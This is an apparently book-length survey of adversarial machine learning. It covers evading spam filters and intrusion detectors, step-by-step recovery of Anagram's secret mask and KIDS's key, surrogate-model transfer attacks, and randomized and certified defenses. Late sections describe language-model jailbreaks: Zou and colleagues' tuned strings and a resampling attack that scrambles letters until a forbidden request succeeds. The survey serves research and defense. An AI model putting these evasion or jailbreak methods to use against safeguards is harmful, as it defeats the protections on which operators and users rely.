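Graham-Cumming thought that removing all feedback easily defeats such attacks. He was probably right about a private filter on one person's computer. But a public mail service can't hide its decisions from its own users, so a spammer can open an account there, send himself test messages and see which ones reach the inbox. Barreno and colleagues accepted that no defender can close every channel, and claimed only that limiting what attackers learn makes their work harder. Cutting bounce messages also means that a legitimate sender no longer finds out when a filter has blocked an important message.

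They also suggested giving the attacker false information. If a mail server had also fetched the remote images in blocked messages, Graham-Cumming's second filter would have learned from wrong labels. The 2006 paper points out that this reverses the roles, with the attacker learning from data that an opponent has corrupted. Neither paper tested the idea.

In a more elaborate version, the defender leads the attacker to believe that the detector never learned to recognize a particular intrusion, and then watches for it. A sudden rise in that intrusion shows that somebody has been studying the detector. Without another way to stop the intrusion, though, the defender would leave a real gap.

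In 2020 Shan and colleagues built a trap into neural networks that recognize images. They trained the network so that an attacker searching for a small change that fools it would tend to find a pattern the team had planted, then checked inputs for signs of that pattern. Carlini soon found altered images that avoided the pattern, cutting the basic version's detection rate to zero. Shan's team then changed the defense. The trap works on attackers who don't know about it, so the defender has to keep it secret.

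### Looking for the prober

An attacker who wants to find the classifier's boundary has to send inputs on both sides of it, which leaves traces. In 2006 Barreno and colleagues proposed using a separate program to group similar inputs, and treating a large new cluster near the boundary as a sign of systematic probing. They expected this to catch only naive attackers. They compared it to detecting port scans, in which an intruder tries one network port after another, and noted that scanners and detectors were already in an arms race.

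Researchers returned to the idea around 2019 for image classifiers offered as online services. Their defenses store a record of each user's queries, or of everyone's, and reject a new query that is too similar to an earlier one. This almost immediately stops an attack that adjusts one image thousands of times. In 2023 Feng and colleagues reported a way around several such defenses. Their attacker first sends test queries and uses the rejections to learn how similar two images can be, then makes each later query just different enough to be accepted. Against recent defenses, this raised the success rate of existing attacks from almost 0% to almost 100%.

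### Finding the boundary from yes-or-no answers

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, asked how many questions an attacker needs. They thought it unrealistic of Dalvi and colleagues to give the attacker perfect knowledge of the classifier. Their own attacker knows the features, has one message that the filter blocks and one that it accepts, and can submit any other message and see the verdict. He also has an ideal message, the one that makes the best sales pitch, and every change to it costs him something:

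cost = a₁·|change in feature 1| + a₂·|change in feature 2| + …

where each a is the cost of changing that feature by one unit. He wants the cheapest message that gets through, and he doesn't care about the rest of the boundary.

Suppose a filter measures the amounts of sales talk (s), capital letters (c) and ordinary prose (p) in a message, and blocks it if 2s + c − 4p is more than 6. The attacker doesn't know the formula. His ideal message has s = 5, c = 2 and p = 0, so it scores 12 and the filter blocks it. He proceeds as follows:

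1. He changes the features one at a time towards those of the accepted message. With s at 0 the message passes, so sales talk matters.
2. He tries values of s between 0 and 5, halving the range each time, and finds that the verdict changes at s = 2.
3. He adds one unit of sales talk, which puts the message over the limit by exactly the weight of s. He then tests how far each other feature has to move before the message passes again. Capital letters have to fall by 2 and prose has to rise by 0.5.
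4. He now knows that a unit of prose counts for as much as two units of sales talk, in the opposite direction, and a unit of sales talk for as much as two units of capitals.

The spammer's ideal message is three units of sales talk over the limit. He can cut those three units or add 1.5 units of prose. If each unit cut or added weakens the message equally, he adds prose. If adding a unit of prose weakens it three times as much as cutting a unit of sales talk, because the prose buries the advertisement, then cutting does 3 units of damage and adding prose does 4.5, so he cuts.

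Each search takes about nine questions to reach a precision of 0.01, so the number of questions grows roughly in proportion to the number of features. Lowd and Meek proved that an attacker can use these searches to get as close as he likes to the message he would most prefer among those the classifier lets through.

Most spam filters record only whether a word is present, which makes the attacker's task harder because he can't adjust a word by degrees. Lowd and Meek proved that finding out whether a particular word ever affects the verdict can be NP-hard, which means that no fast general method is known. But the attacker doesn't need to know this. He starts with the list of changes that turn his ideal message into the accepted one, and drops any change that isn't needed to get through the filter. Then he looks for pairs of changes that he can replace with a single one, and repeats both steps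 until neither shortens the list. If all changes are equally undesirable to him, the final list is at most twice as long as the shortest possible one.

They tried this on two linear filters, one naive Bayes and one maximum entropy (another name for logistic regression), trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages that users had labeled. The attacker could add words to a message or remove them, choosing from either 23,000 dictionary words or the 1,000 most common words in the training mail.

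| Filter and word list | Median words changed | Median queries | Most queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, dictionary | 23 | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
| Naive Bayes, common words | 34 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| Maximum entropy, dictionary | 10 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
| Maximum entropy, common words | 12 | 10,000 | 95,000 |

Half of the disguised messages used at most 17% more word changes than the minimum possible, and none exceeded the minimum by more than 50%. These figures leave out the attempts in which the attacker never found a first word that affected the classification, which were 16% for naive Bayes and 28% for maximum entropy. Lowd and Meek thought the attacker could usually have succeeded by starting from different messages. They designed the procedure to be easy to analyze, so it used more queries than a practical attacker would need.

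### Good words

A spammer would rather have one list of words to paste into all his messages than a perfect disguise for one of them. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek measured how many words the list needs to get half of the blocked spam past the same two kinds of filter.

Without any feedback, the spammer has to guess which words to add. Random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, probably because so many spammers had already tried them. Common English words worked better, but the spammer needed about 850 or more of them. The best method was to choose words that are frequent in ordinary texts, such as news articles, and rare in spam. Both kinds of text are free to download.

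An attacker who can test messages against the filter first finds one that it only just blocks, by moving word by word between a legitimate message and a spam message. He then adds each dictionary word to that message in turn, and any word that gets it through is a good one. A slower version also finds which good words have the most weight.

| Spammer's method | Words to add, naive Bayes (queries) | Words to add, maximum entropy (queries) |
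|---|---|---|
| Best guess, no feedback | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| First good words found | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Best good words | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

The maximum entropy filter was more accurate than naive Bayes on ordinary mail, missing 31% fewer spam messages, but it gave some words very large weights. These weights made it harder to attack by guessing but easier to attack with feedback. A stronger penalty on large weights forced the spammer to use 60% to 100% more words, but the filter was still easier to attack than naive Bayes.

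Whether a spammer will send 60,000 queries depends on what he gains. Lowd and Meek calculated that sending 100,000 test messages is reasonable if it gets 10 million advertisements into inboxes, but even 10,000 may be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts. So a small site with its own filter has some protection that a large mail service lacks.

Lowd and Meek found only frequent retraining effective. They disguised the spam in 5,000 recent messages with good words, added all 5,000 to the training data with extra weight, and tested the new filters on other disguised spam. Before retraining, the best good words had made the naive Bayes filter block 87% less spam and the maximum entropy filter nearly 100% less. Afterwards, both filters blocked about as much as they had before the attack. But the spammer in this test kept using his old list of words, whereas a real one could probe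 the new filter. Lowd and Meek could only hope that defenders would retrain faster than spammers could find new words.

### Classifiers with curved boundaries

A nonlinear boundary is much harder to reconstruct from a classifier's answers than a linear one, but Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010) showed in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* that this difficulty doesn't protect a large family of classifiers. In this family, either the flagged inputs or the accepted inputs form a convex region. Examples include linear filters, the centroid detector, which accepts traffic inside a ball, and the PCA detector for backbone networks.

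Suppose the flagged region is convex, and the attacker wants to keep the total change to his ideal input, summed over all features, as small as possible. He can test whether a total change of at most C will get an input through. The inputs within that limit form a diamond around his ideal input, and each corner changes a single feature by the full amount. If the classifier flags every corner, it must also flag everything between them, because the region is convex, so the attacker knows he needs a total change greater than C. If one corner gets through, he has a disguise with a total change of C. Either result narrows the range for the smallest change that works, and he repeats the test with another value of C.

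With 1,000 features, a diamond has 2,000 corners. If the attacker knows at the start that the answer lies between 1 and 100, he needs nine rounds of at most 2,000 queries each, or 18,000 in total, to get within 1% of it. Nelson and colleagues found a faster search that beats even Lowd and Meek's method on linear classifiers. The number of queries needed to map the whole boundary can grow exponentially with the number of features.

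Their proof assumes that the attacker knows the features and can submit any combination of feature values, though a real packet or program can't always take the values he wants. It also assumes that the classifier stays the same while he probes and always gives the same answer to the same input. These assumptions suggest ways a defender could make evasion harder, such as randomizing the classifier's answers. Nelson and colleagues also ignored stealth, and they admit that an attacker who searches outward from his own ideal input makes his intentions easy to guess.

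### Attacks prepared on a surrogate model

An attacker can avoid all or nearly all probing by training a surrogate model and preparing the attack on that. Graham-Cumming's second filter was an early example, and it needed 10,000 test messages. Later studies found that attackers could manage with far less.

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, compared two attackers trying to get malicious PDF files past a detector. One knew the detector completely. The other knew only the features and the type of classifier, so he trained a surrogate detector on his own files from the same general source, labeling them with the real detector's answers if he could query it. Both attackers could add content to a file but not remove any. According to the summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, the surrogate's training set was a fifth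 the size of the detector's, and both attackers were highly successful against support vector machines, in some cases after only five modifications.

Two of their choices explain why such attacks also work on the real detector. An input that only just crosses the surrogate's boundary may fall on the wrong side of the real one, so their attacker moves it as far across as his limit on changes allows. The surrogate is also unreliable for inputs unlike its training data, so the search can favor changes that make the malicious file resemble known harmless ones. This may take more changes, but the file is then more likely to evade the real detector.

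In 2014, Šrndić and Laskov tried the approach on PDFrate, a public website that scored uploaded PDF files by how likely they were to be malicious. Its developers had published a description of many of its features. Šrndić and Laskov compared attackers who knew only those features with others who also had the training data, a copy of the classifier, or both. Simple attacks substantially lowered PDFrate's scores and accuracy, even when the attackers had to collect their own files and train a substitute classifier. PDFrate also read parts of a file that PDF viewers skip, so attackers could add content there without changing what the file did.

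When Papernot and colleagues tested transfer attacks on handwritten digits in 2016, the success rate varied widely with the pair of models. Images altered to fool logistic regression also fooled a support vector machine 91% of the time, but a neural network only 6% of the time. Images altered to fool a decision tree fooled the neural network less than 1% of the time. An attacker or defender who tests with a poor surrogate may therefore wrongly conclude that the target is secure.

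Attacks published in 2017 targeted commercial services that train a model on a customer's data and answer queries with it. The attackers saw only the label returned for each query. They used about 6,400 queries to a service run by MetaMind to train a surrogate model, and the service misread 84% of the digits they altered using that surrogate. About 800 queries were enough to reach 96% against a model hosted by Amazon and 89% against one hosted by Google. The task was easy, and the changes to the images were plainly visible, though people could still read the digits.

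### Where transfer weakens

In these studies, the attackers usually knew what the classifier measured. Everyone can see an image's pixels, but a malware detector's designers choose its features, so an attacker may not know them. In the 2018 study that introduced StingRay, Suciu and colleagues also described attackers by what they know and control in four respects: the features, the algorithm, the training instances, and leverage, meaning which features they can change. They named the model FAIL, after the initials. When they limited an existing test-time attack on a malware detector in these respects, it became less effective, partly because the attacker didn't know all the features.

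Suppose a malicious app has ten suspicious features, each worth one point, and the detector blocks anything with four points or more. The attacker knows six of the features and removes them all. His surrogate model, which uses only those six, now gives the app a score of 0, but the real detector still counts four points and blocks it. He has no reason to think anything is wrong until the app is blocked, and then he doesn't know what to change.

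Hiding features no longer protects the classifier if they are closely related to the known ones, since changing a known feature may also change a hidden one. It also protects less when the attacker can submit apps and see how they are classified, because the hidden features still affect the results.

It is also unclear how many attackers use elaborate methods. *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*, a 2022 paper by Apruzzese and colleagues, includes a case study of phishing pages that a commercial detector had trouble recognizing. The pages' makers had used simple tricks such as cropping, blurring or covering a company's logo. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that security staff have reason to give elaborate attacks a low priority.

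This doesn't make secrecy more valuable, because someone who blurs a logo and tries again needs neither the model's weights nor a surrogate. It does suggest that a defender with limited time should deal with the simple tricks first.

### Scores, query limits and copied models in 2025 and 2026

Withholding scores is now a common precaution, and its value is easy to calculate for a simple model. If logistic regression reports a probability p, then

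ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

When a service returns a linear classifier's scores, each score gives the attacker an equation in the unknown weights. With 1,000 features, 1,001 well-chosen queries reveal the whole model, apart from rounding. If the service reports only the label, the attacker has to search for the boundary along each feature, as Lowd and Meek's attacker did, which takes roughly ten times as many queries or more. In 2016 Tramèr and colleagues copied models on services run by Amazon and BigML with methods that included solving these equations. They also found that harmful copying was still possible when the service withheld the scores.

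Language models have the same leak. A model computes its scores for tens of thousands of possible next tokens from a much shorter list of internal numbers. An attacker who collects enough complete sets of scores can find the length of that list by counting how many of the sets are independent. In 2024 Carlini and colleagues used this to recover the whole final layer of two older OpenAI models for less than $20. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to make the attack harder. The change protected little, because the final layer is a tiny part of such a model, but it also had little effect on ordinary customers.

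Providers of language models worry more about distillation, in which a competitor trains a model on another model's answers. Providers can't withhold the answers, but since 2024 OpenAI has shown users only summaries of its models' reasoning, citing competition as one reason. In February 2026 Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts meant to draw out the reasoning of its Gemini models. That month, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

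That comes to fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which many honest customers exceed. A limit on each account would hardly have slowed the campaigns, so providers look for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment details and large numbers of similar prompts. The 2006 proposal to look for clusters was the same idea on a smaller scale. Nobody outside the companies can tell how well it works, because the companies report the campaigns they find and can't count the ones they miss.

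An attacker can also use a copied model to develop attacks on the original, but may not need a copy. In 2023 Zou and colleagues tuned strings of characters on freely downloadable language models until those models answered harmful requests. The same strings worked on closed models that the team had not queried during the tuning, succeeding 66% of the time on Google's PaLM 2 and 2% on Anthropic's Claude 2. Other researchers have since found such transfer unreliable, so keeping a model's weights secret gives some protection. Secrecy doesn't explain the difference between the two success rates, because both companies kept their weights secret.

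### What secrecy can be trusted to do

In the good-word experiments, denying the spammer feedback increased the number of words he had to add to a message. With unlimited queries, he needed 29 words to get half of his blocked messages past naive Bayes. With no queries, he needed 112, or up to 257 if he compared spam with a less suitable collection of texts. For the maximum entropy filter, the number rose from 9 to between 149 and 735. A defender cannot gain more than this by withholding feedback, because the spammer can still use public texts to choose his words.

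Limits on queries slow an attacker down. If a mail service allows 100 test messages per account per day, the 3,083 queries for a first list of good words take 31 days from one account, or a week from five. The 61,982 queries for the best list take a week from 89 accounts. If the service retrains every week and the good words change, the spammer has to start again each time. If it retrains once a year, the limit delays him by only a week. The limit also stops helping when accounts are cheap, and the 24,000 accounts that Anthropic found suggest that they are.

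Secrets are more useful to the defender if they can be replaced. A threshold, a set of weights or a sample of the training data can change with every retraining, so a leak does limited damage. The feature list of a product installed on a million computers will eventually become known, and the vendor can't easily change it. The safest plan is to choose a classifier that would be good enough even if the attacker knew everything about it, and to treat any secrecy as an extra obstacle. A defender who relies on secrecy alone may not notice when it fails, because an attacker who works on a surrogate sends nothing to the real system until the attack is ready.

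## Randomizing the classifier

The easiest way to replace a secret is to draw a new one at random. Between 2006 and 2010 researchers proposed three ways to randomize a classifier. A defender can place the classifier's boundary at random once and keep its position secret, add randomness to every decision, or choose at random what the classifier measures.

### Where chance enters

Barreno and colleagues suggested the random boundary in 2006 to slow down targeted training-time attacks, which have to move the boundary past one particular point. Suppose the centroid detector that keeps all its data has 1,000 stored points, and the exploit is two radii from the centre. An attacker who knows the radius needs about 1,718 points to bring the exploit inside the ball. If the defender secretly picks a random radius between 0.9 and 1.1 times the old value, the attacker has to allow for the smallest radius,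 both when placing points and when deciding to stop, and needs about 2,400 points, or 40% more. However, the defender gets more false alarms whenever the chosen radius is smaller than the old one.

In 2010 Barreno and colleagues proposed randomizing a classifier's decisions as a defense against probing. The classifier assigns each input a probability of being harmful and flags it with that probability, so an attacker searching for the boundary gets contradictory answers. The researchers warned that the attacker can in principle still get the same information with more work, and they expected the defense to suit few situations.

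If a randomized classifier gives the wrong answer a fifth of the time, an attacker who sends each query nine times and takes the majority answer is wrong only about 2% of the time. This takes nine times as many queries, while the defender misjudges a fifth of ordinary mail. Limiting the randomness to inputs near the boundary spares most ordinary mail from these errors, but it also lets the attacker detect when he is close.

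Keeping secret which parts of the input a detector measures defends against padding, the method used in the blending attacks on PAYL. An attacker who doesn't know which parts the detector will examine together can't tell how much padding to add or where to put it.

### The price of a fresh draw

Random decisions have another weakness when the attacker can try again. A filter without randomness that catches a message once will catch every copy. If a filter instead catches each copy with probability 0.9, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 22 copies gets through is about 90%. With a catch rate of 99%, the attacker needs 230 copies for the same chance, and a spammer can easily send that many.

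The defender can avoid this problem by drawing a secret once and keeping it, so that the same message always gets the same answer. But the secret then doesn't change while the attacker looks for it, and whatever he finds remains useful until the defender draws again. An attacker with many targets may not need to look. If 1,000 sites each draw their own secret and a message would pass under a tenth of the possible secrets, it reaches about 100 sites.

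Today's language models usually choose each word of an answer partly by chance, and this fresh randomness can help an attacker who keeps trying. In December 2024, Hughes and colleagues described an attack that resends a forbidden request with random capitals and scrambled letters until one version works. With 10,000 versions of each request, it succeeded on 89% of requests to OpenAI's GPT-4o and 78% of requests to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

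### Anagram's secret mask

In 2006 Wang, Parekh and Stolfo, in *Anagram*, tried to stop the disguised packets that had defeated PAYL. Their detector records every sequence of n bytes in normal traffic, without counting how often each occurs, and stores each one as a few bits in a compact table. The score of a packet is the share of its sequences that the detector has never seen:

score = new sequences / all sequences

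Anagram is based on the idea that an attack on an unknown flaw has to send the server something it has not received before. It also keeps a table of sequences from known attacks, and a new sequence that appears in this table counts five times.

Wang and colleagues trained Anagram on 90 hours of traffic to a university web server and tested it on the next 72 hours, using six real worms and other attacks. At the setting that caught every attack, Anagram raised false alarms on 0.006% of packets when it used five-byte sequences. A version that compared frequencies, as PAYL does, raised 14 times as many. The researchers then adapted the worm that had evaded PAYL, padding its packets with long web addresses from the target site. The padding looked normal, but the encrypted worm and the code that unpacks it still made up at least 15% to 20% of the sequences. Anagram caught every variant, though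 in the worst case the false alarm rate rose to about 0.1%.

An attacker might still dilute the harmful part further, so Wang and colleagues added a secret mask, for instance a random string of 100 zeros and ones. Anagram repeats the mask along the packet, collects the bytes under the zeros into one part and those under the ones into another, scores each part, and uses the higher score. Suppose a packet has 1,000 sequences, 150 of them new, and the threshold is 20%. The whole packet would score 15% and pass. If the mask puts 110 of the new sequences into one half and 40 into the other, the first half scores 22% and Anagram flags the packet.

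The mask can't be completely random. Switching parts at every byte destroys the sequences that Anagram uses, so each run of zeros or ones has to be at least ten bytes long. Very unequal parts caused many false alarms, so Wang and colleagues limited the larger part to twice the size of the smaller. They drew ten masks for each sequence length. On average the false alarm rate was comparable to the rate without a mask, but it varied more, especially for short sequences. An operator therefore has to test their own mask before relying on it.

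The mask does not stop an attacker who puts a single instruction in each packet and fills the rest with normal data. To catch this attack, Anagram would have to flag almost anything new, causing false alarms on 10% to 25% of all packets. Wang and colleagues proposed sending the flagged packets to a slower, instrumented copy of the server, as Cretu and colleagues later suggested. By their formula, if the copy is 20% slower, diverting a tenth of the traffic raises the average response time by 2%, although they give 1%.

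Wang and colleagues assumed that an attacker couldn't learn the mask before breaking into the machine. They did not test attacks that try to discover it.

### Recovering the mask

Eight years later Pastrana, Orfila and colleagues (2014), in *Randomized Anagram revisited*, showed that an attacker can learn the mask from outside if he can send packets and find out whether Anagram flags them. Pastrana Portillo (2014), in *Attacks Against Intrusion Detection Networks*, describes the method in full:

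1. Take a normal packet and put bytes that hardly ever occur in normal traffic, such as control characters, near its start, so that Anagram flags it.
2. Remove these bytes one at a time until the packet passes. One more rare byte in the same part of the mask will now get it flagged again.
3. Move a single rare byte along the packet, one position at a time. Where Anagram flags the packet, the position belongs to the same part as the start. Where it doesn't, the position belongs to another part.
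4. Repeat this with several packets and take a majority vote, because a rare byte has no effect where the sequences are already new. If the mask has more than two parts, start again from a position in the next part.

Votes from 15 packets were enough to recover a two-part mask of 128 bytes perfectly. Each packet requires many queries, because the attacker has to try the rare byte at every position. By the steps above, 15 packets take about 1,900 queries, or 4,500 if the attacker doesn't know the mask's length and allows for up to 300 bytes. Masks with more parts are harder to recover but also cause more false alarms. For a mask with seven parts and 256 bytes, one passage of the thesis reports that 40 packets recovered 82% of the mask, while another gives an average error below 7% for the same number of packets. Either accuracy would be enough for evasion, because the mistakes lie near the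 borders between parts.

Getting the detector's verdicts is the hard part in practice, and Pastrana Portillo does not claim that the attack is feasible against a real network. He suggests that the attacker could be an outside auditor with temporary access to the detector, have an accomplice inside, or infer the verdicts from response times.

Pastrana and colleagues also found that an attacker who knows the mask can evade Anagram more easily than a version without one. In their version, the detector joins the separated pieces of each part before scoring it, which probably creates sequences that no real packet contains. Scores rise for all packets, and in their tests they rose most for harmless ones, so the operator has to raise the threshold. An attacker who doesn't know the mask gains little from this, but one who does can spread his code over the parts so that each stays below the threshold.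 He can also hide code where the sequences already count as new, which adds nothing to the score. Pastrana Portillo demonstrated such an evasion with a script-injection attack on a website.

Changing the mask often would help, and it requires no retraining because Anagram uses the mask only to score packets. With a new mask every hour, the attacker has to make thousands of queries and use the result within the hour. With a new mask for every packet, he has no fixed mask to recover, but he can resend his packet until a mask lets it through.

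### A detector with a key

KIDS, the keyed intrusion detector that Mrdovic and Drazenovic proposed in 2010, is modeled more openly on encryption, where the method is public and only the key is secret. Its key is a set of byte values. The detector splits each packet into words at these bytes and learns which words are normal. With "=" and "&" as the key, it splits "user=anna&id=7" into "user", "anna", "id" and "7". With "=" and "n", it gets "user", "a", "a&id" and "7". An attacker without the key doesn't know which words the detector will get from his packet. Mrdovic and Drazenovic reported that the detector caught attacks in web traffic equally well with different keys.

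In *Key-Recovery Attacks on KIDS, a Keyed Anomaly Detection System* (2015), Tapiador, Orfila and colleagues found that an attacker who gets feedback on his probes can recover the key extremely easily, with few queries. They gave attacks for attackers who see the detector's scores and for those who see only its verdicts.

The number of possible keys gave KIDS little protection. There are 2²⁵⁶ sets of byte values, far too many to try, but an attacker can test each of the 256 values separately. He puts the value between two words that the detector knows. If the value is in the key, it separates the words, and the packet looks more normal than it would if the three ran together. With a good cipher, a key that is nearly right is as useless as any other wrong key, so an attacker can't recover it piece by piece. Anagram's mask can also be attacked one position at a time. Replacing the key in KIDS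 takes more work than replacing the mask in Anagram, because the model of normal traffic depends on the key and the defender has to train it again.

### The case for mixed strategies

In 2008, Biggio, Fumera and Roli hid a spam filter's decision function by giving random weights to the classifiers in an ensemble. A spammer who doesn't know the weights has to change more words than necessary or risk changing too few. They supported the idea with an experiment on spam and an analysis based on Dalvi and colleagues' game model, though they later judged their results from that model inconclusive.

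The general argument for randomizing comes from game theory, which calls a random choice among several actions a mixed strategy. Suppose a defender has two filters and can run only one on each input. The table shows how often each filter catches each of two attacks.

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 90% | 30% |
| Filter B | 20% | 80% |

If the defender always runs A, an attacker who knows this uses attack 2 and is caught 30% of the time. If the defender always runs B, the attacker uses attack 1 and is caught 20% of the time. If the defender tosses a fair coin to choose between A and B for each input, he catches either attack 55% of the time, and knowing about the coin doesn't help the attacker. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in games of this kind, where one side's gain is the other's loss, the defender always has a best mixture that he can reveal without doing worse.

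The 55% applies to a single attempt. An attacker who can try five times gets through at least once 95% of the time. Mixed strategies therefore work best where a failed attempt has serious consequences for the attacker. Since 2007 the police at Los Angeles airport have used a program based on game theory to randomize checkpoints and dog patrols. Someone they catch with a bomb can't try again, whereas a spammer can send another message after one is blocked.

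Vorobeychik and Li (2014) asked how much a defender should randomize if the attacker first learns what he can about the classifier from its answers. In their models, the best policy was usually one of two extremes. Against targeted attacks, the defender should choose among his classifiers with equal probability, even if some are less accurate. Against indiscriminate attacks, he should normally not randomize. This fits the 2006 table by Barreno and colleagues, which listed randomization only against targeted attacks.

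### Averaging over the randomness

Researchers later used randomness again to defend neural networks that recognize images. If the network behaves differently on each run, the direction that most increases its error also changes, so an attacker who follows that direction step by step wastes many steps.

In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defenses accepted at a leading conference, two of which relied on randomness. One randomly switched off some of the network's internal units, and the other resized each image by a random amount and placed it at random within a blank border. To attack them, Athalye and colleagues computed the direction in which to change the image for many random draws and followed the average. Averaging 30 independent draws shrinks the random part of the error by a factor of √30, or about 5.5, while the part common to all draws remains. The attack cut the accuracy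 of both networks to zero while changing each color value by at most 8 on a scale of 255. Athalye had earlier used the same averaging to make a plastic turtle that a network mistook for a rifle from almost any angle.

The attack succeeds because a random classifier still gives each answer with a fixed probability, which the attacker can estimate and then try to change. Barreno and colleagues' 2010 warning also holds for deep networks.

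Mixtures of whole networks have had a similar history. In 2020 Pinot and colleagues argued mathematically, with supporting experiments, that choosing at random between networks can resist a strong attacker better than any single network. Two years later Dbouk and Shanbhag designed an attack for such mixtures and found them easier to fool than one network with ordinary adversarial training. Earlier attacks had been too weak to show this. The mathematical argument may still hold, but it has no practical benefit until someone finds networks whose weaknesses differ enough.

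### Noise with a guarantee

Randomized smoothing uses noise to prove that small changes to an input can't alter the answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published the best-known form in 2019. The defender makes many copies of an image, adds random noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ to every color value, runs the network on each copy, and gives the most frequent answer. If the network picks that answer with probability p, which must be more than one half, no change to the image shorter than

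R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the smoothed answer. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squares over all color values, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Suppose σ is 0.5 and the network classifies 90% of the noisy copies as "dog". Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, so R is 0.64. The proof works because a small change to the image shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds largely overlap. Even for the worst possible network, a change of length 0.32 leaves at least 74% of the copies classified as "dog", and lowering that share to 50% takes a change of length 0.64. Averaging over the noise doesn't help the attacker, because the guarantee applies to the averaged classifier itself.

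The defender has to estimate p from a limited number of copies. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 per image and accepted a 0.1% chance that a guarantee is wrong. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same answer, the defender can conclude only that p is above about 0.99993, which limits R to 3.8σ. More noise raises this limit but also hides details that the network needs. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, their classifier was provably correct on 49% of test images for changes up to length 0.5, and on 12% for changes up to length 3. In 2022 Carlini and colleagues raised the 49% to 71% by putting an existing image generator in front of an existing classifier to remove the noise, without any new training.

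These lengths are small. Turning one pixel from black to white is a change of length 1.73, well outside the guarantee in the example. A change of length 0.64 spread evenly over a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels alters each color value by less than half a level out of 255. Several groups showed in 2020 that noise cannot give useful guarantees for large images if the attacker may change every pixel by a fixed amount, because the provable amount per pixel shrinks as the number of pixels grows. Stickers and rotations usually make much longer changes, so the guarantee doesn't cover them. An attack outside the radius may still fail, but the defender has no proof that it will.

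In its 2025 taxonomy, NIST lists randomized smoothing, adversarial training and formal verification among the few defenses against evasion that have remained effective, and notes that all of them reduce accuracy or take more computing time. Randomized smoothing can require running the network thousands of times per answer, which would multiply a service's computing bill, and this has kept the method mostly in research.

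In 2023 Robey and colleagues applied smoothing to language models. Their method, SmoothLLM, makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each, and follows the majority of the model's responses. It cut the success rate of Zou and colleagues' machine-tuned strings to below 1% on several models. SmoothLLM's guarantee assumes that changing a few characters breaks the attack. That is reasonable for near-gibberish that only works when every character is in place, but a harmful request in ordinary English is usually still readable after a few typing errors.

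## Testing a defense against an attacker who knows it

Randomized smoothing comes with a proof of robustness, but for most defenses the only evidence is that some attack failed, which means little if the attack was weak. The hardest test is an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defense, and few of the early defenses were tested against one.

### How the inventors tested the early defenses

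The inventors of a defense usually tested it against the attack that had prompted their work, using one dataset. Nelson and colleagues tested RONI with attack messages designed for an undefended SpamBayes. Rubinstein and colleagues tested Antidote with attacks aimed at older detectors, and Perdisci and colleagues tested their ensemble the same way.

Nelson and colleagues knew about this gap. They noted that users might inspect their training mail and remove attack messages, and that attackers could then change the size and wording of the messages to avoid notice, but wrote that "we avoid pursuing this arms race here". That is reasonable in a paper whose main purpose was to show that the attacks work. But the same paper proposed RONI, and anyone who relies on RONI needs to know how well it works once attackers adapt to it.

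Some researchers tested the assumptions behind their own defenses. Cretu and colleagues tried attacks that persisted through the whole training period, and Biggio and colleagues simulated a spammer who knew every weight in the filter.

Testing on random inputs can't replace testing with a deliberate attack. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials have only a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, but an attacker looks for it on purpose.

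### What adaptive attacks did to later defenses

After 2014, the same weakness in testing appeared in research on image classifiers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) examined ten recent methods for detecting altered images. One method retrained a handwritten-digit classifier with an eleventh class for altered images. The retrained network flagged 98.5% of the images that Carlini and Wagner had altered to fool the original network. When they attacked the retrained network directly, every attempt succeeded with changes only about 10% larger. None of the ten methods withstood an attacker who knew everything about it. Five gave no extra protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple images.

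An adaptive attack can also fail because its designer made a poor choice. One of the ten methods runs a network many times with different units switched off at random, and rejects an image if the answers vary too much. Carlini and Wagner's first attack on it combined the network and the detector into one formula, and the detector still caught 60% of the altered images. They found that the search for a good change worked badly because the formula mixed quantities of very different sizes. They then drew several fixed versions of the network and looked for changes that fooled all of them. This attack succeeded 98% of the time. If they had stopped after the first attack, they would have reported that the detector stops most attacks by a fully informed opponent.

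Two later studies repeated the exercise. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner also defeated randomized defenses by averaging. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues followed with *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). The last column of the table uses their estimates.

| Study | Defenses tested | Defeated, at least partly | Inventors who had tried an adaptive attack |
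|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, 2017 | 10 | 10 | Almost none |
| *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, 2018 | 9 | 7 | About a third |
| Tramèr and colleagues, 2020 | 13 | 13 | Nearly all |

By 2020, almost everyone who proposed a defense tested it with adaptive attacks, but the defenses still failed. Tramèr and colleagues found that many inventors had reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defense, without adapting it to their own. They had expected one of the defenses to hold. It used a classifier and a separate detector for each class, and rejected an image if the detector for the predicted class gave a low score. The inventors' attack tried to raise the scores of all the detectors for wrong classes, although an attacker needs to fool only one. Tramèr and colleagues targeted one class at a time. With the detectors set to reject 5% of ordinary images, this cut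 the accuracy under attack from 30% to 11%.

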